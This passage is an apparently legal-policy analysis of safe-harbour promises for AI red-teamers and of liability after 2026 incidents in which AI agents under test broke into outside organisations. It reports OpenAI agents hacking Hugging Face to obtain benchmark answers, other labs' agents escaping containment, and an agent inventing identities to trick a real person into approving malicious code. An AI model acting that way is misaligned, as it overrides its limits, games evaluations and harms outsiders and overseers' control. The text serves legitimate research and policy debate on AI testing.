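The exemption also covers only certain crimes. VdA describes the Portuguese one as covering unlawful access and unlawful interception, which leaves out damaging data and computer forgery. A tester who corrupts a model's training data would need some other protection. Belgium's protection does not cover offences such as breaking and entering, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), a guide to the law in different countries. Even if a red-teamer met every condition about reporting and harm, neither law would excuse her for making child abuse images or stop a developer from closing her account.

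## Company promises not to sue or ban testers

Since 2024 researchers have been asking AI companies to promise in public that they will not sue good-faith testers or close their accounts.

### The 2024 proposal

The request comes from the safe-harbour paper that Longpre and 22 co-authors published in March 2024. They adapted it from the promises software companies already made to security researchers, and from a 2022 proposal to protect people who study social media. Many of the authors had tested AI systems themselves, including Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney banned.

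"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" compared the policies of seven developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere). All but Cohere had terms that prohibited common kinds of safety testing, such as jailbreaking, whatever the tester's reason. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its system if the tester disclosed what she found, but it made no explicit legal promise, according to a summary of the paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for enforcing their rules against them, and the paper found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

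Several companies had bug bounties, which pay people for reporting security flaws, and some also promised not to sue. The promises covered traditional problems such as breaking into accounts, but not harmful answers from AI models. OpenAI widened its promise to include "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper, so at least one company could make this change quickly.

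To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, and Midjourney had done so most often. Southen lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. The authors withheld most of the other details to keep the researchers anonymous, so nobody else can check whether the suspensions were unfair.

They also described subtler effects. Researchers picked milder topics, such as testing text when images would have revealed more. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack on their own machines without an account. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and the authors admit that it leaves out anyone the terms had frightened away altogether. It is good evidence that the problem exists, but we can't use it to estimate how common the problem is.

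### What companies and testers would each promise

Under the model *legal* safe harbour, the company treats research that follows its disclosure rules as authorised under the CFAA, makes no claim under section 1201 and waives its own terms as far as the research requires. The paper calls this "indemnifying" researchers, which is too strong, because an indemnity would normally mean paying a tester's costs if somebody else sued her, and the model text does not offer that.

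Under the *technical* safe harbour, the company makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts and does not restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests. It reviews research proposals through an independent process, hears appeals and reinstates accounts it suspended by mistake.

The promise not to ban testers is harder to keep, because a company's monitoring software receives much the same prompts from researchers as from criminals. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. The first is to let universities or charities approve researchers in advance and give them access that the company can trace. Each institution would be responsible for misuse by its own people. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social media data. The second is an open appeals process after a suspension. Advance approval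 would avoid interrupting a researcher's work, but Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could still exclude institutions that criticise it when choosing its partners.

In return, the researcher would test only the systems the policy covers. After reporting a flaw, she would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. She would not disrupt the service or destroy data. If a chatbot showed her someone else's private information, she would have to stop, report it and delete her copies. That is a sensible way to protect outsiders, but it limits what she can learn, because one leaked message proves that a chatbot can leak but not how often it does.

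More than 350 researchers and advocates eventually signed an open letter that accompanied the paper. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that few companies actively protected outside research, and that none of the seven developers did so comprehensively. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also took up the proposal, arguing that a safe harbour would add to the evidence about AI's risks.

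### The developers' policies in 2026

The main developers' protection still does not cover jailbreaking. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to bypass the safeguards of its chatbot, Claude, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The company may limit, suspend or close an account if it only suspects a violation. It also forbids banned users to return through another account, the way Southen returned to Midjourney.

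The policy's exception for security research falls under the rules about using Claude to attack other systems and does not cover attacks on Claude's own safeguards. Bias testers are better off because Anthropic invites users to report biased answers, and a tester who asks ordinary questions from one account probably breaks no rule.

Anthropic's bug bounty has separate rules. In the 7 May 2026 version, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to find and disclose vulnerabilities under the policy. Jailbreaks and harmful content are out of scope, though the company gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. A researcher who jailbreaks Claude without permission and reports it there therefore seems to have no promise that Anthropic won't sue her or close her account.

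Even security researchers get less than the 2024 proposal would give them. They may not tell anyone else about a flaw until Anthropic confirms in writing that they can, and the policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. One useful protection is that a vulnerability stays under the version of the policy in force when the researcher disclosed it, even if Anthropic later changes the policy.

OpenAI now pays for reports of a wider range of safety problems. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) invites reports of attacks in which text planted by a stranger takes over a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. The company also pays for reports of leaks of its proprietary information and of ways to evade account bans, so a tester could earn a reward at OpenAI for demonstrating something like what Southen did at Midjourney.

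However, the programme excludes jailbreaks, except in private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons, which researchers must apply to join. OpenAI's policy for cataloguing security flaws also excludes jailbreaks. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI has its own network of outside red-teamers. The company vets them, decides which of them get work, and uses some for as little as five to ten hours a year.

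Google draws a similar line. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found that Google's bounty distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack. It accepts three and sends reports about forbidden content elsewhere. Only one of the twelve systems, which belongs to an AI incident database, gave any guidance on CSAM. A tester who gets an illegal image by accident needs to know not to attach it to her report, but the developers' forms did not include this warning.

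A company can reasonably decline to pay bounties for jailbreaks, because the supply is almost endless and fixing one may do little about the next. But it can still promise not to punish the people who find them. When a company ties its legal promise to the bounty, as Anthropic does, its choice of what to reward also determines whom it promises not to sue.

Some tests are also difficult to run with the access that companies offer. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on health chatbots, points out that researchers need to test the website that patients use. Companies block large automated tests there. The programming interface is easier to use but may behave differently, for instance because it lacks a patient's account history or the website's safety filters. The paper finds that these researchers have "no reliable permission pathway" and compares them to security researchers before safe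 harbours became normal.

### HackerOne's standard promise

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a ready-made promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, for its customers to adopt. It already had one for conventional security research, and added the second partly because of the Justice Department's 2022 policy. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the wording of the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", and HackerOne had pressed the department for guidance on AI.

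HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* commits an adopting company to three things:

1. It exempts good-faith AI research from any terms of service that would get in the way.
2. It does not sue the researcher or report her, even if she bypassed its technical protections.
3. If someone else takes legal action against her, it helps to make known that she acted in good faith, if she asks and it has the information.

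The promise not to *report* a tester goes further than the 2024 text, because prosecutors are unlikely to bring charges over a test they never hear about. The promise cannot override a legal duty to report, such as the duty to report CSAM in the United States.

To qualify, the researcher must be looking for a "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". She must try to avoid harm, use what she learns mainly to make the system or its users safer, and report it to the company while the programme is running. The promise may not cover her if she withholds her findings until someone pays, takes sensitive data, or copies the system to build a competitor. The phrase "unintended outcome" matters most to bias testers, because it means they do not have to argue that bias is a security flaw. For example, the discovery that a hiring chatbot marks women down can qualify even if nobody attacked the chatbot.

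The statement is weakest on account suspensions. A company that has waived its terms should have no reason to suspend someone for breaking them, but it does not expressly forbid suspension or provide an appeal. Researchers get most of the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but only a little of the technical one.

It is also unclear how many companies have made the AI promise, because HackerOne does not appear to have published a list of adopters. The launch announcement names Anthropic, Uber, General Motors and others as HackerOne customers, not as adopters of this promise, and Anthropic's policy of May 2026 uses its own wording. HackerOne applies its older promise to new programmes by default, but each customer has to choose the AI one. A company that does so gets a badge on its page and can switch the promise off only through HackerOne, which should discourage it from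 dropping the promise in the middle of an argument.

### The EU code

European officials have obtained a broader promise from some of the largest developers. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The code's safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, requires signatories to give a suitable number of independent external evaluators free access to those models.

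Signatories also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' confidential data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. That limit is much better for researchers than having to wait indefinitely for written permission.

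The main limitation is that evaluators have to apply. A company must publish its selection criteria, but it decides who meets them. Someone who opens an account and starts jailbreaking without applying doesn't count as an evaluator, so the code gives selected testers roughly the protection that the 2024 letter proposed for everyone.

| Promise | Whom it protects | Does it cover jailbreaks? | Does it protect the account? | Who judges good faith? |
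|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model text by Longpre and colleagues | Anyone who follows the rules | Yes | Yes, with reasonable efforts | Not the company alone |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Anyone who tests an adopter's own AI and follows the rules | Yes | Not expressly | Not the company alone, according to HackerOne's guide |
| Anthropic's bug bounty | People looking for security flaws | No | Not expressly | Anthropic |
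| EU code | Evaluators whom the company accepts | Yes | Yes | The code sets conditions but names no judge |

### The newspaper that "hacked" ChatGPT

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that their chatbots reproduced its articles word for word and falsely attributed other information to it (IPWatchdog, *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive*, 2025). To produce examples for its complaint, the newspaper gave the model the beginning of an article and recorded what the model wrote next.

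In February 2024, OpenAI accused the Times of hacking. It alleged that the Times had paid someone who needed tens of thousands of attempts and exploited a bug that OpenAI was committed to fixing. The Times's lawyers answered that they had only used the product to look for evidence of copying.

Longpre and colleagues cite the accusation as proof that the legal risks to testers are "not theoretical". They overstate its importance by describing OpenAI as trying to get the case dismissed on this ground, when OpenAI also had ordinary legal arguments, such as that some of the claims were too old. Still, any researcher would notice that a leading developer had used the word "hack" for typing prompts into its product.

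On 26 March 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss the claims of direct copying and the claim that OpenAI contributed to copying by its users, but he dismissed others, including some under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (Bloomberg Government's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025)). He let the case proceed without deciding whether the Times had hacked anything, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. OpenAI could still argue to a jury that ordinary users would never see answers like those in the Times's examples. That is a fair point about how much the examples prove, but it has little to do with hacking.

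A safe harbour would probably not have helped the Times. HackerOne's definition and the 2024 proposal's both require testers to use their results mainly for security or safety, but the Times wanted to win a lawsuit. A promise not to sue also would not stop a company from criticising how its opponent gathered evidence.

Some developers have gone further to discourage such tests. Longpre and colleagues report that the licence for Meta's Llama 2 ended a user's access if the model's output became part of an intellectual property case. Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". A researcher like Southen could reasonably have thought the warning was aimed at them.

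### Prosecutors and outsiders

A company can waive its own claims, but it cannot rule out a prosecution or a lawsuit by someone else. HackerOne's statement explicitly does not bind third parties or authorise tests of their AI systems. This is a serious limitation because many AI products involve several companies. Claude, for example, is available on Anthropic's website and inside other firms' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. A researcher who attacks Claude in Cursor may need promises from both Anthropic and the company behind Cursor.

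AI agents make this worse because they act on other people's websites and services. OpenAI's safety bounty covers some tests of the connections between its agents and outside tools, but only if the researcher also obeys those tools' terms. Suppose she wants to know whether a malicious email can make an agent forward a user's private messages. OpenAI would welcome the result, and she can keep other people's messages out of the test by using her own accounts, but she still doesn't have the email provider's permission.

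Anthropic's bounty rules require researchers to comply with all applicable laws. If a test breaks a criminal law, Anthropic can therefore say that its promise not to sue no longer applies, and the researcher may face a civil claim as well as a prosecution.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly recommends that safe harbours exclude conduct that would independently break the law. It also notes that companies can offer protection by contract before any legislature acts. Such a contract is enough for most chatbot tests, since the company is the party most likely to take action against the tester.

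### Who decides what counts as good faith?

In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider the removal of such clauses the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. Anthropic still had such a clause in May 2026, but also said it would generally presume good faith if the researcher followed its rules.

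There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to the company. It can see the account's whole history, including any recent attempts to sell stolen data. It may have to act within minutes, and a criminal could easily copy safe-harbour language into an email. A company that feared defending every suspension before a panel might also refuse to promise anything, which would leave honest testers worse off.

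A company that promises not to sue or ban good-faith testers has most reason to say a researcher acted in bad faith when her results embarrass it. Suppose she reports a serious jailbreak, waits 90 days and then publishes, although the company has asked her to keep waiting. The company may sincerely think she is reckless, while other researchers would say she followed normal practice. If the company's opinion is final, she could not have known beforehand whether the promise covered her.

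A company's sole discretion to decide what counts as good-faith research could even affect criminal liability, because liability under American hacking law depends on whether the owner authorised the access. If the company authorises only good-faith research, it could claim after a dispute that the researcher never had permission. The researcher would then have to rely on a court to reject that claim, though it might well do so.

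HackerOne's guide says that a company should not decide alone or withdraw protection retrospectively. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to established practice in security research. These are good principles, but they appear in the guide and not in the short statement that companies adopt, and the guide does not name anyone to settle a dispute. Established practice is also less helpful for AI. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to publish their prompts.

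Who decides whether a researcher met the conditions should probably depend on whether the company is suing or suspending an account. A judge will hear a lawsuit anyway, so the company gives up very little by letting the judge decide. No court is involved in a suspension, and delay can be dangerous, so the company should be able to act first, provided that someone independent can review the decision soon afterwards. The review needs to be quick because a wrongful suspension, though only a nuisance for a week, can end a research project if it lasts a year.

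A negotiated contract avoids some of this uncertainty. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that when a developer invites evaluators in, their agreement could list which activities are protected and what would end that protection. Evaluators would then have less reason to soften their conclusions for fear of being sued. The paper accepts that this makes agreements slower and more expensive to negotiate. This approach can also help only evaluators whom a developer has agreed to work with.

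### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Promises to outside researchers do not cover a company's own staff. Employees usually know far more than independent testers, but they owe their employer confidentiality and can lose their jobs.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reports both sides for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. According to OpenAI, an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not say what information was involved.

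The researchers disputed this. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him further details. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also feared that the company's statements about the dismissals would discourage other employees from disagreeing openly.

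Both accounts could be at least partly true. A person can break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to make AI safer, and an employer can enforce a genuine rule more eagerly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders cannot tell whether either happened without knowing what the three shared and what the rules said. Even if OpenAI accepted that the three had good motives, that would not show they had followed the rules.

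None of the promises to independent testers would have helped. An outside researcher who finds a flaw through her own account can usually report it to METR without breaching any duty to an employer, but an employee who knows about the same flaw from internal documents may need permission to mention it. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, but they generally cover reports of wrongdoing or danger, and much of what an evaluator needs to know is more routine.

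A developer that invites an evaluator in could deal with this in the agreement by specifying what staff may tell the evaluator and whom to ask when unsure, and by promising not to punish staff for answering questions within those limits. OpenAI could still dismiss someone who leaked trade secrets, and a researcher in Korbak's position would have a written rule to cite.

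## Tests that broke into outsiders' computers, 1988 and 2026

Some tests damage strangers' computers, and no AI company can waive those strangers' legal claims. Computer security researchers faced this problem long before anyone tested chatbots.

### The Morris worm

In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student at Cornell University, began writing a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He had discovered several security flaws in networked computers, and he wanted to show how serious they were by letting the worm spread through them. *United States v. Morris* (1991), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes what happened.

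To limit the worm's effects, Morris designed it to use very little of a computer's time and to check for an existing copy before installing another. But he worried that programmers would block it by making their machines always report a copy, so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often it would reach the same machine.

Morris released the worm on 2 November from a computer at MIT, to hide that it came from Cornell. Machines around the country soon began to crash. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The worm hit leading universities, military sites and medical research facilities. The estimated cost of dealing with it ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 at each installation.

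Stead told an archbishop about his plan in advance, whereas Morris hid where the worm came from and made it hard to detect. Morris had a practical reason for some of this secrecy, since a worm that programmers killed at once would have demonstrated very little. But the secrecy also prevented anyone outside his circle from warning him about the one-in-seven rule.

A jury convicted him under the CFAA, then only a few years old. Unlike Stead, he avoided prison. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the cost of his supervision.

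### Intending the access but not the damage

Morris's offence was intentionally accessing certain computers without authorisation, and thereby damaging information or preventing people from using the machines, causing a loss of at least $1,000. The crashes were a miscalculation, and on appeal he argued that the word "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. A committee of the House of Representatives had lent this reading some support by describing the offence as "malicious damage".

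The Second Circuit rejected Morris's argument that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause harm. The 1984 law had required proof of a state of mind for both the access and the damage, but when Congress rewrote the offence in 1986, it kept that requirement only for the access. Prosecutors therefore had to prove only that Morris meant to enter computers without authorisation. He also argued that he had merely exceeded his authorised access, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court answered that the worm guessed passwords and spread to computers where he had no account.

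The court mentioned Morris's wish to expose bad security when it set out the facts, but did not rely on it in its reasoning. Its approach resembles Baron Bramwell's in *Prince*, where a man who wrongly took a girl from her father ran the risk that she was under sixteen. Someone who breaks into a stranger's computer likewise runs the risk of any damage that follows. The CFAA still contains an offence that works this way, so a tester who breaks in on purpose can be guilty even if she tried to avoid the damage.

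The access also has to be intentional. The court noted that Congress had strengthened this requirement in 1986 because it did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. This did not help Morris, because he had designed his worm to enter other people's machines.

### The tests of 2026

AI developers test whether their models can hack, because a model that hacks well could be dangerous after release. In a typical test, an AI agent (a model that can carry out a long series of actions by itself) attacks a practice target. In 2026 several of these tests affected organisations that had not agreed to take part.

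| Tester | Outsiders | How the incident became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, and later reports of dozens of others | Hugging Face announced an attack, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic checked its past tests after OpenAI's announcement |
| Meta | One company | Meta disclosed it |
| Google | Three companies | Google disclosed it in September |
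| UK AI Security Institute | Real people and organisations online | The institute published its results in August |

OpenAI was testing its AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model tries to exploit hundreds of real software flaws. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to obtain the benchmark's answers. Nobody had told them to do this. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

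Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace its passwords and keys, and hire forensic specialists, according to *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, from the legal news site Above the Law. *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a note from the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. The models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the staff.

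Hugging Face contacted law enforcement and announced the breach on 16 July. The law professor Peter Salib said on a Lawfare podcast that OpenAI had not noticed the attack until Hugging Face told it (Frazier, Salib and Patja (2026), in *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications*). OpenAI then let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They were initially given two days, later extended to six. They worked without pay, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of computing. Their review did not cover the company's culture or staffing decisions, or a later episode in which agents may have compromised OpenAI's own systems. It therefore left out much of what a criminal court would want to know, such as who at OpenAI expected trouble.

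Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during cyber-security tests, and two of the three did not notice. Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration" that left tests connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no connection (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*). Meta gave a similar explanation for its case. Google said that its Gemini model had guessed credentials it believed were within the scope of the test (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

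The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. In 122 runs of a fictional hacking scenario, it counted 19 unapproved actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to trick a real person into approving it. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic said it would investigate with the institute, and OpenAI promised to strengthen shared practices for high-risk tests. The person the agent tried to trick was still an outsider, and an agreement between a government and a developer to test a model does not bind the people the model contacts online.

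Most of this information comes from the testers themselves, and American law may not have required them to publish it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, such as bodily injury. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to bring out deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They conclude that the Hugging Face attack arguably did not qualify as a reportable incident.

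OpenAI has since told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to Stanciuc. The company has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems. The state says some of the agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

### Whose intention counts?

A person who did what OpenAI's agents did would almost certainly have broken the CFAA. Above the Law finds most elements of the offence present: a protected computer, no authorisation, stolen credentials and information taken. The element of intent is missing because no human being meant it to happen.

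Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, considers this a serious obstacle. He told the Associated Press that nothing indicated the companies had directed their agents to enter another network, and that an agent's own intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies" (Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

A judge in a criminal case would probably hesitate to attribute an AI agent's intentions to a company, because an agent is not an employee and no criminal court has treated one as if it were. The argument for doing so is that a company's only intentions are those the law attributes to it from its employees, so the law might attribute an agent's as well. Above the Law cites a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay arguing that legal intent depends on how something functions, not on what goes on inside it. The agents'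 written reasoning, some of which described the conduct as "out of scope and unethical", is evidence for this view.

Other lawyers look for fault in the people who ran the test. Cohen and colleagues point to the CFAA's offence of *recklessly* causing damage. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI disregarded a known risk when it set a highly capable model to exploit software with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside. Michael Zweiback, former head of the cyber-crime section at the Los Angeles federal prosecutor's office, also thinks the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly. Prosecutors would then have discretion over whether to make an example of one.

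This argument has a gap, because the offence that Cohen and colleagues rely on requires the unauthorised access to be intentional, and recklessness concerns only the damage. They cite *Morris*, because the worm did its damage without further direction from Morris, and *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car's system. But Morris deliberately sent his worm into strangers' computers and Porsche deliberately sent its update to the car, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to stay inside the test. *Morris* would help a prosecutor who had already proved intentional access, but the court's remarks on careless access would help OpenAI.

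*Wilful blindness* offers prosecutors a better route. Courts treat a person as knowing a fact if she strongly suspects it and deliberately avoids confirming it, which is worse than being reckless. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, applies this to three situations:

- A user tells an agent to hack someone. The user has the necessary intention, and the agent is only a tool.
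- A user gives a capable agent a vague task, and it hacks someone along the way. Much then depends on how foreseeable that was, and on whether the user avoided asking how the agent worked.
- An agent does something that nobody anticipated. Proving intention is then very difficult, unless the operator had ignored earlier warnings or disabled safety controls.

OpenAI's case seems to fall between the second and the third. It had disabled controls and received warnings. Salib said that in May someone at OpenAI noticed agents breaking the rules of a test and stopped it, but did not raise an alarm. A lawsuit alleges that the company took a compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026)).

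A prosecutor would need to find out what the people who resumed the tests were thinking. They were careless at worst if they believed they had fixed the problem, but much closer to having acted knowingly if they expected the agents to get out again and chose not to look. Salib believes that people at OpenAI did not want their models to attack Hugging Face, and Above the Law doubts that the test was criminally reckless, because developers normally remove safeguards to measure what a model can do. A conviction looks unlikely on the public evidence, but the most important evidence has not been released.

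Section 55, as Lopes applied it in 1885, did not require Stead to know that Eliza's father objected. By contrast, Kerr notes in a law review article that most American laws on unauthorised access require the defendant to know both that they accessed the computer and that they lacked authorisation. Stead's closest modern counterpart would be a developer that aimed an agent at a company in the mistaken belief that the company had agreed. That developer would be guilty under the 1885 rule, but probably not under the CFAA. OpenAI's position is stronger still, because it did not intend to access an outsider's computer, whereas Stead did intend Jarrett to bring him someone's daughter.

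Courts have had less trouble with agents in civil cases where the company behind the agent intended the access. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. Perplexity could not claim that the access was accidental. Alston & Bird reports that the judge applied the ordinary access rules and granted a preliminary injunction, which was on hold during an appeal.

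Mishcon de Reya observes that the next company will also find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen such an attack. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks, the containment measures and the person responsible before switching off a safeguard. Such a record is good evidence of care, but it also proves that the company knew what might go wrong.

### Suing over a careless test

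To win a negligence claim, the injured party has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and caused harm as a result, but not that it intended the harm. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked. American courts generally hold a tiger's owner liable even if the cage was locked. No such rule exists for AI agents, so a claimant would have to prove that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate.

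Hugging Face would be the natural claimant, since it paid for the repairs and the investigators. It could also bring a civil claim under the CFAA, but it would have to prove a violation of the Act, including intentional access. A negligence claim would not require that proof, though American courts are often reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. As of early October, Hugging Face had not sued.

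Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued instead on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's hacking law by "knowingly" causing access to Hugging Face's computers. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that employees or officers acted "with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

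LASST also relies on a California law that took effect in January 2026. It prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. That removes one defence, but LASST must still show the knowledge that the hacking law requires, and OpenAI can still argue that no human had it. LASST's own injury is also rather indirect. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public about the attack.

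LASST is asking for a court order rather than damages. Among other things, the order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation. OpenAI already has to obey that rule, and if the attack in July was an accident, such an order would not have prevented it. LASST's request that OpenAI stop unfair business practices that threaten serious harm is more promising, because it addresses how the company runs its tests.

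California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader case on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It accuses the company of creating a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares) and of misleading people about how closely it controlled its tests. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

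Because the state does not accuse OpenAI of hacking, it avoids most of the argument about intention and can concentrate on what the company should have foreseen and what it told the public. If OpenAI promised strict control while its staff were missing signs of escape, the good purpose of the tests would not make the promise true. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified (The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)). That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it also suggests the danger was well known.

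### The gap in British law

British prosecutors would face much the same difficulty. Mishcon de Reya notes that the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access, which OpenAI does not appear to have had. Charging the offence of impairing a computer would not solve the problem. Recklessness about the impairment is enough for that offence, but the accused must still have known that her act was unauthorised.

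The law therefore treats two kinds of tester differently. A researcher who knowingly enters a hospital's appointment system to warn the hospital about a flaw commits an offence even if she harms nothing, while a company whose badly contained agent shuts the same system down probably does not. Reform campaigners have concentrated on the researcher, who needs a defence. The company's case may call for a new offence. Mishcon de Reya asks whether Parliament should punish the negligent or reckless release of a system that can cause real cyber harm.

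Such an offence would need careful limits, because it might discourage developers from testing for hacking ability at all. It could also apply to the AI Security Institute, which let agents onto the internet to see what they would do. One of them tried to trick a person, who would have had little reason to care whether the tester was public or private. Parliament would have to decide whether both kinds of tester should face the same penalties.

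### The argument over a liability exemption

By late September the FBI had not announced an investigation into any of the American companies. Its director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that the attacks were "the new frontier". He said the bureau should go after people who created models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". That description would exclude OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, based on what they have disclosed. But Patel was talking about how to use the bureau's resources, and his remarks do not bind prosecutors.

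According to Tucker, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone associated with it who violated criminal law. In June, President Trump had signed an executive order directing the department to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI agents. The order does not widen the CFAA, so prosecutors still have to find someone who had the intent the law requires.

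The department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research does not fit these incidents well. OpenAI had a good reason for testing its own model, but its agents did not enter Hugging Face's systems to improve Hugging Face's security.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers he opposed the "liability exemption" that he said AI laboratories were asking for. Tucker expects a fight like the one over Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields technology companies from liability for what other people post on their sites.

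There is a reasonable case for some protection. Developers need to know whether a model can hack before they release it. A company that fears enormous damages claims may test less and search less thoroughly for past mistakes. Anthropic found its three incidents by checking its own records, and two of the affected organisations might otherwise never have known about them. Arnold and Llerena argue that when reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose an incident attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

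But a full exemption would leave Hugging Face to bear the losses from a test it had no chance to refuse. OpenAI chose the test, benefited from the results and could have spent more on containment. Bonta makes this objection in the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), arguing that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The exemption would also go much further than the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, in which a company gives up only its own claims. Under the exemption, the government would give up outsiders' claims for the benefit of the company that ran the test.

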